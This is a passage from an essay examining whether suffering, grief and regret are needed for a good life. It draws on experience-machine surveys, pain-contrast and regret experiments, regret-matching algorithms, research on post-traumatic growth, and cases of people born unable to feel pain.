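Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the first Boris version. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant worries, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and only 12 to making the machine half of Boris's past. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, though people may just be more willing to gamble with somebody else's life. The irrelevant worries included the machine breaking down and people being left behind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers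 surveyed by Guido Löhr also refused the machine because they couldn't ignore a husband and son, or because a girlfriend would be sad.

The encyclopedia gives two reasons for caution about Rowland's result, which seems to favor reality. First, he didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said that it made no difference. The second problem is harder to answer. If people give up nothing by choosing reality, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that it matters should choose it, so the choice doesn't show how much they care about it.

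According to Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, hedonists take these surveys to show that there is no widespread intuition against their view. In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to plug in. The surveys do show that refusing Nozick's original machine is poor evidence of how much people value reality. But if hedonism were true, everyone should have chosen the more enjoyable life for Boris, and 45% didn't. Some of them may have been biased or confused, but it still seems likely that most people care about both pleasure and reality, and care about reality largely because of the people in it.

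However, both of Boris's lives include hardship. In the machine he would still feel as though he were striving for his goals and grieving, so people who chose reality can't have been voting for suffering. In Weijers's American survey, people who had felt depressed in the past week were more willing to plug in, which is slight evidence that people who suffer more are less attached to lives that contain suffering. That would not be surprising, but Weijers admits that he was searching for connections among many variables, so the result may be chance.

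### Pleasure from a pill

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, only 29% of people said they would plug into Nozick's experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that provided pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their overall functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the experience pill doesn't test Nozick's claim, because someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and only gives up having feelings that suit it.

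That makes the pill a better test of whether people want to suffer. A woman who took it could go to her father's funeral, know that he was dead and feel wonderful. Perhaps the 47% who refused wanted to be able to grieve, though some may just dislike drugs. But more than half accepted, so the wish to keep painful feelings either isn't universal or is weak enough for the promise of pleasure to overcome it.

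In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which everyone is attached to a machine that gives constant pleasure but doesn't simulate a world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should try to bring about. Nobody in it would suffer, but most of the students may have objected because people would no longer have conversations or raise children.

### How much happiness is enough

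*How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, that asked people what level of happiness they would choose if they could have any level. The studies also asked about pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, lifespan and intelligence. Many people did not choose the maximum, though economists and philosophers have often assumed they would. *How Much Happiness Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, a news summary from Briefly, gives 70–80% as the typical choice.

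The answers also differed between cultures. Hornsey and colleagues call a culture "holistic" if it emphasises contradiction, change and context, as many East Asian traditions do. People from these cultures chose less happiness and pleasure for themselves than others did, though their ideals for society were no different. In comments published by Medical Xpress (2018), Hornsey concluded that people's ideas of perfection "embrace both light and dark".

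That may be reading too much into the numbers. The same people also chose less than perfect health, and hardly anyone thinks an ideal life needs some illness. Some may avoid the top of any scale, or think that total happiness sounds manic. People can also want only 75% of the possible happiness without wanting any misery. Feldman's Stoicus, for example, would score very low on sensory pleasure, but he isn't suffering.

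### How people rate their regrets

People speak well of regret. *Praise for Regret* (Saffrey, Summerville and Roese, 2008) reports a survey of 45 adults, recruited in public places, about thirteen emotions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement averaged 4.62 with favourable statements about regret and 3.51 with unfavourable ones. For eight other negative emotions, including anger and guilt, the averages were almost equal, at 3.96 and 3.85. Joy, love, pride and feeling relaxed together averaged 4.71 on the favourable statements, barely more than regret.

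But the favourable statements were all about usefulness: the emotion helps me know how to act in future, keeps me from repeating mistakes, and is useful overall. Someone could agree with all of them and still prefer to learn the same lessons painlessly. Spinoza, who thought repentance was useful for most people but not a virtue, could have agreed too.

In a second study, 54 students rated twelve negative emotions for five possible benefits, from avoiding mistakes to getting on better with other people. Regret had the highest average for all five, but its lead over guilt was never statistically significant. The students also reported more regret than they thought a friend would. This could be a form of boasting, since people usually think they have more good qualities than others do. People may also notice their own emotions more easily than their friends'.

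Saffrey and colleagues stress that they measured people's beliefs about regret, not its effects. They cite earlier research in which people who brooded more on their regrets were less satisfied with their lives. Calling a regret useful may itself be a way of coping with it.

### Trusting the judgments

When doctors began giving women ether and chloroform in childbirth in the 1840s, the Philadelphia obstetrician Charles Meigs objected because he thought labour pain was a desirable and healthy sign of the life force. He had spent decades attending to pain that nobody could prevent, and people naturally look for a purpose in such pain. Now that relief is available, few people share his view. Our respect for grief and regret may have a similar origin, because everyone who has thought about them has had to live with them.

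A judgment can have an unflattering origin and still be true, so we need a way to check it. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for status quo bias. If someone thinks that both less and more of something would be bad, she needs to explain why the present amount happens to be best. A man who says that people with half as many heartbreaks would be shallow probably wouldn't want his daughter to have twice as many. He could answer that people need a few heartbreaks to learn from and that more would crush them. That is sensible, but it treats heartbreak as a means to learning. Some people also have ten times as many heartbreaks as others, so the present amount can't be right for everyone.

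Even an unbiased preference may not show what is good for the person who has it. The man who wouldn't leave his girlfriend, for example, was thinking about what was good for her. People, even a majority of them, can also be wrong about their own good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument from the machine is best read as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good in itself. The inference is weaker when something else, such as status quo bias, could explain the same preference.

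The usual reply is that a theory of value has to start from our judgments. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, recommended beginning with considered judgments, those we make calmly and with nothing to gain, and then adjusting our principles and judgments until they fit together. Hedonists rely on judgments too, since their best evidence is the judgment that agony is bad. If adaptation discredited every judgment about suffering, hedonists would have no theory either. But Rawls's method lets us give up a judgment when we find a better explanation for why we hold it than that it is true, and Meigs's view of labour pain is a good candidate.

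None of these surveys asked people to compare two real lives that differed only in how much suffering they contained. If two lives had the same friends, work and discoveries, but one also included ten years of migraine, very few people would choose the one with migraine. Grief is a harder case. Suppose a woman's husband dies at sixty, and she can either mourn him or remember him just as accurately and feel fine. Many people would choose to mourn in her place, and would think the marriage poorer if she didn't. But most of them would surely prefer a life in which he stayed healthy and the couple both lived to ninety, if that were also an option.

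## Experiments on pain, contrast and learning from regret

People who say in surveys that regret is useful, or that they would settle for less than perfect happiness, may be guessing about causes. They may think that pleasure would become dull without pain, or that they would repeat their mistakes if these never hurt. Experimenters can test these guesses by changing one thing and measuring what happens. If something painless can produce the benefits people credit to pain, they have less reason to want pain in the best life.

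### Pleasant pain

Most people know how good it feels when discomfort stops. *Pleasant Pain Relief and Inhibitory Conditioned Pain Modulation*, a laboratory study of relief, asked its participants to imagine walking for twenty minutes through a snowstorm at −30°C and then coming into a warm house. The indoor air feels wonderful after the cold, though people don't notice it before they go out.

Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of context*, went further and made pain itself feel pleasant. They heated the left arms of 16 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner, using temperatures adjusted for each person to produce warmth, moderate pain or intense pain. In one session, volunteers saw a signal for warmth on a screen. Half the time they got warmth, and half the time an upward arrow appeared and they got moderate pain. In the other session, they saw a signal for intense pain,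 but half the time a downward arrow appeared and they got moderate pain instead. The moderate heat averaged about 49°C and was the same in both sessions.

The volunteers rated each sensation from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant). On average, they rated the moderate heat −1.2 when it replaced warmth and +1.1 when it replaced intense pain. Their skin and two brain regions that react to pain also responded less to it in the second case, so they probably weren't just hiding their discomfort.

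This is good evidence that contrast can change how a pain feels. But each session was half one kind of heat and half another, so we can also work out how pleasant each session was overall.

| Session | Better half | Worse half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth or moderate pain | +2.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| Moderate or intense pain | +1.1 | −4.0 | −1.45 |

The session in which volunteers found pain pleasant was much worse than the other, even without counting their dread, which they rated at 5.7 after that session and 2.7 after the other. They would have been better off without the intense heat.

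The contrast effect may also be weaker in ordinary life than in the scanner. Leknes and colleagues predict that it would shrink or vanish if a single session included all three temperatures. A person with a bad back also has warm baths and good dinners, so a day of milder pain may not feel pleasant to her. They add that a single scale from pain to pleasure can't record both feelings at once, and some volunteers may have felt both.

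### Whether a smaller pleasure would do

The volunteers liked the painless warmth best, but they always felt it in a session where the alternative was pain. Someone who thinks pleasure needs pain could say this was why they liked it so much. An experimenter could test this by giving people good chocolate after they held a hand in ice water, ate a dry cracker, or ate slightly worse chocolate. If people enjoyed the good chocolate equally in all three cases, pain would be no better than the cracker or the worse chocolate at heightening pleasure by contrast.

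Leknes and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a relevant study of macaque monkeys. Neurons in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes, responded to the preferred reward when the only possible outcomes were rewards, and to getting nothing when the alternative was an electric shock. So these neurons could respond to the better outcome whether or not the other was unpleasant. A neuron's firing is not enjoyment, but activity in the neighbouring regions that became more active in the human volunteers during pleasant pain also tends to rise and fall with how much people like things.

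Pain may do more than provide contrast. Brock Bastian and colleagues, including Leknes, argued in a 2014 review, *The Positive Consequences of Pain*, that it also sharpens people's attention to their senses, makes them feel entitled to a treat, and brings them closer to others who shared it. In one of Bastian's experiments, people who had just held a hand in ice water enjoyed a chocolate biscuit more than people who hadn't. In another, strangers who did painful tasks together felt closer and cooperated more afterwards.

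These are real benefits, but each has other causes. Strangers also grow closer by singing together, and most people feel entitled to cake on their birthdays. We also can't tell from the biscuit experiment whether the extra enjoyment was worth the pain of the ice water.

Experiments like these could at most show that pain often increases pleasure. All the participants had felt pain before, so studying people who have felt hardly any would still be a harder test of whether pain is necessary.

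### Hardship people choose

People sometimes volunteer for pain outside experiments too. In a Taipei Times article about his book *The Sweet Spot*, the psychologist Paul Bloom calls hedonism "an awful theory" of what people want. He borrows an example from the economist George Loewenstein, who described serious mountaineering as misery from beginning to end. Climbers are cold, hungry and frightened. They are also often bored, because they spend days waiting out the weather in a small, smelly tent with people they have stopped speaking to, yet they plan another trip once they are home.

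Bloom concludes that people want meaning as well as pleasure. He reports that people who call their lives meaningful worry more than people who call their lives happy, and that the countries where people find the most meaning tend to be poor. These correlations don't show that worry or poverty makes life more meaningful. A nurse may find her work meaningful because her patients need her, and worry about them for the same reason, without the worry adding to the meaning.

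Bloom himself says that people don't seek out suffering, only meaning, and that difficulty comes with it.

Experiments on effort suggest that people can value difficulty even when it involves no suffering. *The Effort Paradox*, a 2018 review by Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola, describes how people generally avoid effort yet value some things more for having worked at them. In an experiment by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely, people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box offered an average of 78 cents for it, while others offered 48 cents for an identical ready-made box. The effect disappeared when people didn't finish the job or had to take their work apart. Participants seem to have valued succeeding at a task that would make hardly anyone suffer.

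Effort may also supply contrast. Thomas Zentall and colleagues reported in 2000 that pigeons preferred a coloured light that had followed twenty pecks to one that had followed a single peck, though both led to the same food. One explanation is that the light was a bigger improvement after twenty pecks than after one. Other researchers have failed to repeat the result, so it is weak evidence. But if it is right, a dull chore can make a reward more attractive without causing pain.

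### Two wheels

*The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on whether good decisions need regret, which involved people with brain damage. Players gambled on a computer, choosing one of two wheels on each turn. Each wheel had two sectors with different outcomes, a gain or loss of 50 or 200 units, and larger sectors were more likely to come up. After an arrow spun and stopped, the player rated her feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy).

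On some turns, the arrow spun only on the wheel she had chosen. If she lost 50 and saw that the same wheel could have paid 200, she could be disappointed with her luck. She could regret her choice only on the other turns, when arrows spun on both wheels and she also saw what she would have got by choosing differently.

Eighteen people without brain damage felt bad when they lost 50 and the other wheel would have won them 200, and worse than when the 200 they missed was on their own wheel. They hardly minded losing 50 when the other wheel would have lost them 200. They could even be unhappy about winning 50 when the other wheel would have won them 200, but they enjoyed the same win when the other wheel lost.

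These ratings also bear on the question of contrast. A player enjoyed her win of 50 more when the wheel she hadn't picked landed on a loss of 200. She may well have known from experience what losing was like, but nobody had to suffer that loss for the contrast to increase her pleasure.

Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex also preferred winning to losing, and were somewhat disappointed when their own wheel could have paid more. But the result on the other wheel didn't affect how they felt. The experimenter checked on every turn that they had registered both results, so they weren't ignoring it. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes felt regret as usual.

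The patients also chose differently. Camille and colleagues estimated how much each group's choices depended on a wheel's expected value (its average payout over many spins) and on avoiding regret. Expected value influenced both groups about equally. The people without brain damage also avoided regret, but the estimated effect of regret on the patients' choices was a quarter as large and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On average, the people without brain damage won 367 units and the patients lost 110.

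### Whether regret improved the choices

The game may not show that people need regret to choose well, because Camille and colleagues arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often than the other, so that players had enough bad moments. Over a long run of fair spins, a player who always takes the higher expected value will earn the most, with or without regret. So the patients' losses may reflect this set of wheels more than how well they would manage their money elsewhere. *Je ne regrette rien* (2005), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, reports that the experimenters were accused in a comment in *Science* of constructing the task wrongly, though the blogger found their reply more convincing.

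With other wheels, avoiding regret would lose money. Suppose one wheel has a 20% chance of winning 200 and otherwise loses 50, and another has an 80% chance of winning 50 and otherwise loses 50. Their expected values are

$$0.2 \times 200 - 0.8 \times 50 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 50 - 0.2 \times 50 = 30.$$

The second wheel is better by an average of 30 units a turn. But a player who chooses it could lose 50 while the first wheel wins 200, which leaves her 250 behind. If she chooses the first wheel, she can end up at most 100 behind. In the model Camille and colleagues used, avoiding regret means avoiding the largest possible gap of this kind, however unlikely it is. A player who cared only about that would choose the first wheel.

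People may buy tickets in the Dutch postcode lottery because they imagine how bad they would feel if their postcode won and they had no ticket. *Regret and its avoidance* (Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues, 2005) mentions this as a suggested explanation for the lottery's popularity.

In their own experiment, Coricelli and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 healthy people during 192 turns of a similar game. On half the turns, the computer chose the wheel, so the players had no decision to regret. When players chose for themselves and saw both results, part of their orbitofrontal cortex became more active the more they had missed out on by not choosing the other wheel. As regrets accumulated, the same region became active just before they chose, and they avoided regret more often as the game went on. Part of what they learned was how to avoid a bad feeling, and the researchers note that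 this can reduce expected value.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a single regret. *Once bitten, twice shy* is about regret that leads to "non-adaptive" switching, in which someone abandons a choice she should have kept. If a man has an accident on the safer of two roads, he may regret choosing it and take the more dangerous one for years, though McQueen would say he has no reason to regret his choice.

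Later research also indicates that regret doesn't depend on the orbitofrontal cortex alone. *Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* reports that patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the head, felt joy and disappointment much as other people did but rated their regret abnormally. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of research on brain damage, reports that patients with prefrontal damage think less often about what might have been. They do as well as anyone else when asked specific questions about it, so they can apparently still make the comparison.

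### Ten tokens in the other box

Researchers can test children differently, because many don't seem to feel regret until they are about six or seven. *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?* (O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney, 2014) reports four experiments with 326 children. Each child chose one of two boxes and won one token, which she could later exchange for stickers. The experimenter then showed her that the other box held ten tokens. She counted as having felt regret if this made her sadder and an earlier round, in which both boxes held one token, had not.

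The next day she had the same choices and could pay one token to switch boxes. An attentive child would switch only when the other box held ten.

In the first experiment, 6 of the 26 five-year-olds felt regret, compared with 23 of the 24 nine-year-olds. One five-year-old switched sensibly, compared with 19 nine-year-olds. The older children might have done better simply because of their age, but two further experiments compared six- and seven-year-olds with one another. In one, 26 of the 38 children who felt regret switched sensibly (68%), against 10 of the 32 who didn't (31%). In the other, which also allowed for differences in vocabulary, the figures were 62% and 35%.

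Regret alone was not enough to make children switch sensibly, since none of the six five-year-olds who felt it did. Most of them switched both times, apparently because they liked trying a new box.

In the last experiment, the experimenter asked the children how many tokens each box held before they chose on the second day. Nearly all of them remembered, including those who had felt no regret. After this reminder, 35 of the 36 who had felt regret switched to the box with ten tokens, and so did 21 of the 24 who hadn't.

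O'Connor and colleagues suggest that regret helps by bringing the earlier result to mind at the right moment. If so, a question from an adult can do the same, at least for tokens. Even with the question, the children who hadn't felt regret still switched more often than those who had when there was nothing to gain. They may have been less inclined to compare the boxes, or more willing to give something up to try the other box.

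### Regret as a subtraction

Computer scientists use "regret" for a number. In learning theory, which studies how programs can improve with experience, a program's regret is the total reward it would have earned by always choosing the single best option, minus the reward it did earn:

$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{a_t,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward from option $i$ in round $t$, $a_t$ is the option the program picks in that round, and $T$ is the number of rounds.

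Regret matching, a method that *Once bitten, twice shy* compares to human regret, is one way to reduce this number. The program keeps a running total for each option. After every round, it adds what that option would have scored and subtracts what the program actually scored. If only one option has a total above zero, the program picks it next. If several do, it picks among them at random, favouring those with larger totals.

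Suppose there are two options, A and B, and the program starts with A.

| Round | A pays | B pays | Program picks | Program gets | Regret so far | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | B | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | B | 3 | 3 | 1 |

After the first round, B's total is 4 − 1 = 3, so the program switches to B. After the second, A's total is −3 and B's is still 3, so it stays with B. Always choosing B would have earned 12, and the program earned 9, so its regret was 3. If it had stuck with A, it would have earned 7 and had a regret of 5. A did better than B in the third round, but unlike the man on the dangerous road, the program didn't change its choice because of one such result.

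With two options and payments between 0 and 10, the method's expected regret per round over $T$ rounds is at most $10\sqrt{2/T}$, whatever the pattern of payments. This limit falls as the number of rounds grows, and is about 0.14 after 10,000 rounds.

This takes only addition and subtraction, and we don't have to suppose that the program feels anything. The calculation does require the result the other option would have given, which the players could also see when both arrows spun. Other methods work without this information by trying each option from time to time.

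The number also doesn't depend on whether the payments are good or bad. If every payment in the table were 100 higher, the program would make the same choices and have the same regret. An essay on Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering describes a similar result for a simple program that learns from rewards over a fixed lifespan. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change how the program should behave, because every possible course of action gains the same total. (If the lifespan weren't fixed, higher rewards could give the program a reason to keep itself running.) So one might hope for creatures that learn from better and worse pleasures, or "gradients of bliss", without any pain.

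The essay doubts that it would be so easy. It quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagines building a robot that learns only from pleasure. If the robot enjoyed looking after an injured leg, it would try to get injured. Schubert also doubts we would have got rid of the pain if we made all the robot's feelings pleasant to some degree but it still screamed for help when hurt. Tomasik agrees that changing the numbers alone would not change the experience. But he thinks suffering could still be reduced a great deal, and points out that naturally cheerful people usually hold down jobs as well as anyone else.

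Punishment sometimes teaches faster than reward. Reducing Suffering cites old experiments in which rats learned to choose between two options more quickly from punishment, and people learned more quickly from being told they were wrong. But when there are only two options, "wrong" is more informative than "right" because it also reveals the correct answer, whereas someone who was right may just have been lucky. One study found no difference when there were four options. At least in the experiments with people, the information may have mattered more than any unpleasantness.

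Simple programs therefore show that learning from a bad choice doesn't logically require pain, but not that people can learn without it. A programmer can make the subtraction happen after every round, but people forget, change the subject and make excuses, and a painful feeling may be what brings them back to the comparison. The experiment with the children suggests that a well-timed question can sometimes replace the feeling. But those children already wanted the tokens and only needed to remember where the tokens were. The man who spends his rent money on drink may remember well how last month ended, and nobody has shown that asking him about it would be enough to stop him.

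## Life histories, and people who feel little pain

The children in the token experiment got a second chance after one night, but people who say that suffering made them better usually mean a slower change, such as the patience the cook may have gained from her bankruptcy. Psychologists can't assign misfortune at random, so they follow large groups for years and compare people who had bad luck with those who didn't. Another comparison is with the few people who feel little pain because of their genes.

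### A little adversity

Seery, Holman and Silver (2010), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, asked 2,398 American adults whether they had ever experienced any of 37 bad events, including bereavements, assaults, serious money trouble and floods. They counted up to four occurrences of each event. Half the sample reported seven or more occurrences in total. Over the next two years, the researchers measured distress, difficulty functioning, stress symptoms related to the September 11 attacks, and satisfaction with life.

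On the whole, people who had been through more did worse on all four measures. But people with a few bad events did better than people with none, and those with two to four tended to do best. If we plot distress against adversity, the line falls at first and then rises, which makes a U. For satisfaction the U is upside down. The fitted curve is

$$S = 0.34x - 0.10x^2$$

where $S$ is how much more satisfied someone is than a person with no adversity, in standard deviations, and $x$ is the amount of adversity, on a scale where a second event counts for more than a twelfth. Satisfaction peaks at $x = 1.7$, where it is 0.29 standard deviations higher than at zero, and by $x = 3.4$ the advantage has gone. About one person in eight had more adversity than that. The curve for distress is lopsided. At its best point people were 0.13 standard deviations less distressed than those with no adversity,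 but at the high level they were 0.38 more distressed.

People with some past adversity also coped better with new trouble. Bad events from the previous six months predicted a clear rise in distress among people with no earlier adversity, a smaller rise among those with a lot, and hardly any among those with some.

Seery and colleagues suggest that manageable stress toughens people much as exercise makes them fit. They acknowledge that their data can't prove this. Only 194 people reported no bad events, and on average they were poorer, less conscientious and less emotionally stable than people who reported two to four. The U-shape remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences. But some of the 194 may have hurried through the survey. Someone who ticks no events and answers the rest at random will look unusually distressed, because most people report few symptoms.

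If the curve does show cause and effect, most people in the sample would have done better with fewer bad events, since 69 percent had five or more. The toughness might also have a painless source. In an experiment cited by Seery and colleagues, infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their own food and water later showed less fear and explored more than monkeys without that control.

Later research supports some of this. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* reports a laboratory study in which people with moderate past adversity found ice water less painful than others did. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* links more bad events to more depressive symptoms and lower life satisfaction, especially among women. That agrees with the overall trend in Seery's data and doesn't rule out a small dip in symptoms among people with only a few bad events.

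### Remembering that one has grown

In 1996 the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun gave the name "post-traumatic growth" to positive changes people experience through struggling with a trauma. Their questionnaire covers closer relationships, new possibilities, personal strength, spirituality and appreciation of life. In various studies, 58% to 83% of people reported growth.

*Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) distinguishes growth from recovery. A father whose only child dies of leukaemia may withdraw from his friends and later become close to them again. He has grown only if the friendships become better than they were before the child fell ill.

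To report growth accurately, a bereaved father would have to judge his friendships now, remember how good they were years ago, compare the two, and work out how much of the difference came from his child's death. People are bad at this. *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* points out that people tend to think they improve over time even without a trauma, so someone who has been through something terrible can easily attribute that perceived improvement to the event.

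Patricia Frazier and colleagues (2009) avoided the problem by surveying students twice and focusing on the 122 who had experienced trauma between the surveys. The students' reports of growth matched the measured change only for spirituality, and they tended to overestimate how much they had developed. Those who reported more growth had also become more distressed, which suggests that believing one has grown may be a way of coping. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, a study of the first wave of COVID-19, also describes the link between perceived and actual change as often small.

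So when the cook says her failure taught her patience, she may be right, but her own account is weak evidence. In ISSEP's *Do we really know if adversity makes us stronger?*, a researcher who has spent ten years on the question writes that nobody has settled whether adversity brings lasting improvement, even if people can think of vivid examples.

### Growth after good events

Even if people grow after bad events, they may not need them to grow. Ann Marie Roepke proposed the term "postecstatic growth" in 2013 for growth after very good experiences. When she asked people about the best things in their lives, they described deeper relationships, more self-esteem and more meaning in life, much as trauma survivors do.

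Mangelsdorf and colleagues tested both ideas together. They screened over 200,000 search results and kept 122 studies, with 98,436 participants, that measured people at least twice instead of asking them how they had changed. The events ranged from cancer, bereavement and unemployment to marriage, childbirth and a first job. About half of the studies began before the event, which is necessary to tell growth from recovery.

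For each study they divided the change since the first measurement by the standard deviation at that measurement. They then fitted a curve to show how the change $d$ developed over the months $t$ after the event:

$$d = b_0 + b_1 \ln(t+1)$$

Here $b_0$ is the immediate effect and $b_1$ the speed of the later rise. For relationships after a bad physical event, such as a serious illness, $b_0$ was −0.48 and $b_1$ was 0.21. Scores therefore fell by about half a standard deviation at first, returned to their starting level after about nine months, and were 0.20 standard deviations above it after two years. The table applies the same calculation to the other two outcomes that improved. The margins of error are wide, and for self-esteem the initial drop may be due to chance.

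| Outcome | Just after a bad physical event | Back to the starting level | After two years | Good events compared with bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | −0.48 | 9 months | +0.20 | No clear difference |
| Mastery (managing one's life well) | −0.25 | 2 months | +0.55 | Better after good events |
| Self-esteem | −0.23 | 17 months | +0.03 | No clear difference |

Meaning in life and spirituality, which people often credit to suffering, didn't reliably improve. Mangelsdorf and colleagues found no clear difference between the effects of good and bad events on meaning, though only one study had measured meaning after a good event. They couldn't make the same comparison for spirituality because no study had measured it after a good event.

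The best evidence that suffering can do good concerns relationships. In studies that began only after the event, relationships went on improving for longer after bad events than after good ones, and the few studies with comparison groups pointed the same way. Mangelsdorf and colleagues say that suffering might matter more than good events for relationships, though they had data on few good events. Many of these were births, and new parents often get on worse for a while, which has more to do with lost sleep than with happiness.

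Twenty-five studies also followed people who did not go through the event, and on average those people changed about as much. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations for bad events and −0.08 for good ones, and 23 of 30 significance tests showed no significant difference. This apparent growth may therefore come from getting older, other events, or ordinary life. However, people in the comparison groups will have had major events of their own, such as weddings and funerals, which could hide a real effect.

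Studies of children show how hard such results are to interpret. In a Norwegian study, the self-esteem of girls whose parents stayed together rose by 0.43 over seven years, compared with only 0.05 for girls whose parents divorced. In another study, maltreated children's social behaviour improved by 0.26 over six years and other children's by 0.16. Mangelsdorf and colleagues count the second result as support for growth, but the researchers first measured those children after the maltreatment, so they may have been catching up, which is recovery by Mangelsdorf's own definition. Better evidence for growth comes from a happier event. Secondary-school students who went on an exchange gained more self-esteem than classmates who stayed at home.

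Illness studies have a further problem, since the patients who dropped out were most often those who got much worse or died. The averages therefore mainly describe survivors, which makes it hard to judge from them whether illness makes people stronger.

An average near zero can also include some people who grew and others who were harmed, so the cook may be right. But Brady, who draws on research into growth, holds that suffering is necessary for strength of character, and these studies give that view little support. If illness and a new job are followed by similar gains, we have no reason to think that only the illness could have produced them. The belief that bad events affect us more than good ones may also be partly cultural. Mangelsdorf and Eid (2015), in *What makes a thriver?*, found that Americans rated bad events as having more impact than good ones, while Indians did the opposite.

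### Happy lives and meaningful lives

Someone could still argue that suffering makes life more meaningful, whatever it does for self-esteem. Roy Baumeister and colleagues (2013) surveyed 397 American adults about how happy and how meaningful their lives were. The two usually went together, but when the researchers controlled for each in turn, people who had more bad events, stress and worry reported less happiness and more meaning. Findings like this are behind Bloom's remark that people with meaningful lives worry more.

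Holding happiness constant can produce this pattern even if trouble adds no meaning. Suppose happiness equals meaning minus trouble. A woman with 6 units of meaning and no trouble and a woman with 9 units of meaning and 3 of trouble both have a happiness of 6. Among equally happy people, those with more trouble must have more meaning to make up for it. It doesn't follow that either woman would find more meaning if something else went wrong.

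A similar contrast appears from one activity to the next. *Searching for meaning is associated with costly prosociality* describes research in which Choi and colleagues asked people about their feelings during the day. People reported more happiness but less meaning when watching television or going to a party, and the reverse when working or visiting a hospital. But someone visiting a friend in hospital would surely rather the friend were well and at home, even if the afternoon then felt less meaningful.

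In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) looked for the emotions that best identify different kinds of good life, using samples of 158 and 435 people. A relative lack of regret was one mark of a happy life in both samples. Hope and passion marked a meaningful life, but suffering did not. Grief marked only the psychologically rich life, which is full of varied and interesting experiences. It did so in both samples, alongside delight in one and thrill in the other.

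This gives some support to the view that a life without grief would be missing something. But people with many attachments and adventures have more to lose, so their grief may be a by-product of what makes their lives rich. If a widow's marriage made her life richer, it doesn't follow that her husband's death enriched it further.

### Born without pain

In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt physical pain. The researchers had first heard of another child, a street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died before he was fourteen, after jumping off a roof.

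All six children had bitten their lips or tongues badly when they were small, and two had lost the tip of the tongue. Most had had fractures or bone infections, which their families noticed only when a child limped or stopped using an arm. They could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure. They had inherited faults in SCN9A, a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to fire.

Cases like these show how useful pain is. They are weaker evidence about whether pain is good in itself, because the harm came from the injuries. The street performer's inability to feel a knife in his arm doesn't seem bad apart from the injuries it led to.

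Cases of people who feel little pain also bear on Moore's account of compassion, since perhaps nobody can properly pity pain she has never felt. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested twelve people with congenital insensitivity to pain. They recognised pain in faces as well as other people did. They tended to underestimate the pain in films of accidents where nobody's reaction could be seen or heard, though those with more emotional empathy gave higher estimates. Having felt pain seems to help people imagine it, but it doesn't seem strictly necessary for pity. The patients had presumably been sad or frightened, though, and may have drawn on that.

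### A warning that doesn't hurt

The surgeon Paul Brand spent much of his career treating people with leprosy, first in India and then in Louisiana. Leprosy destroys nerves, and Brand came to believe his patients lost fingers and toes mainly because they didn't notice injuries. They walked on broken bones and picked up hot pans. He and a team of engineers tried to build a replacement for pain, as he describes in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey.

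Brand's team put pressure sensors in gloves and socks. When the pressure became dangerous, the patient heard a tone or saw a light. Patients understood the signal but often carried on with what they were doing. The team then tried an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. That worked better, but patients who wanted to finish a job would switch the system off, injure themselves doing the job, and switch it on again. Brand gave up and concluded that a warning has to hurt and be out of the patient's control.

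Brand's experience is the best evidence that human beings need something like pain, and that a warning light is not an adequate substitute. But it doesn't quite prove that the warning must hurt. His patients could easily ignore the painless signals and turn off the painful one. Brand never tried a painless signal that was impossible to override, such as a device that made the hand let go. Our reflexes do this to some extent, since a hand starts to pull away from a hot stove before we feel the burn.

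A mother may need to grip a hot door handle to reach her child. A reflex could make her let go, whereas with pain she can hold on, although she suffers. A good replacement for pain would therefore have to be very hard to ignore but possible to override. Pain meets both requirements well, and nobody has built anything else that does.

### Jo Cameron

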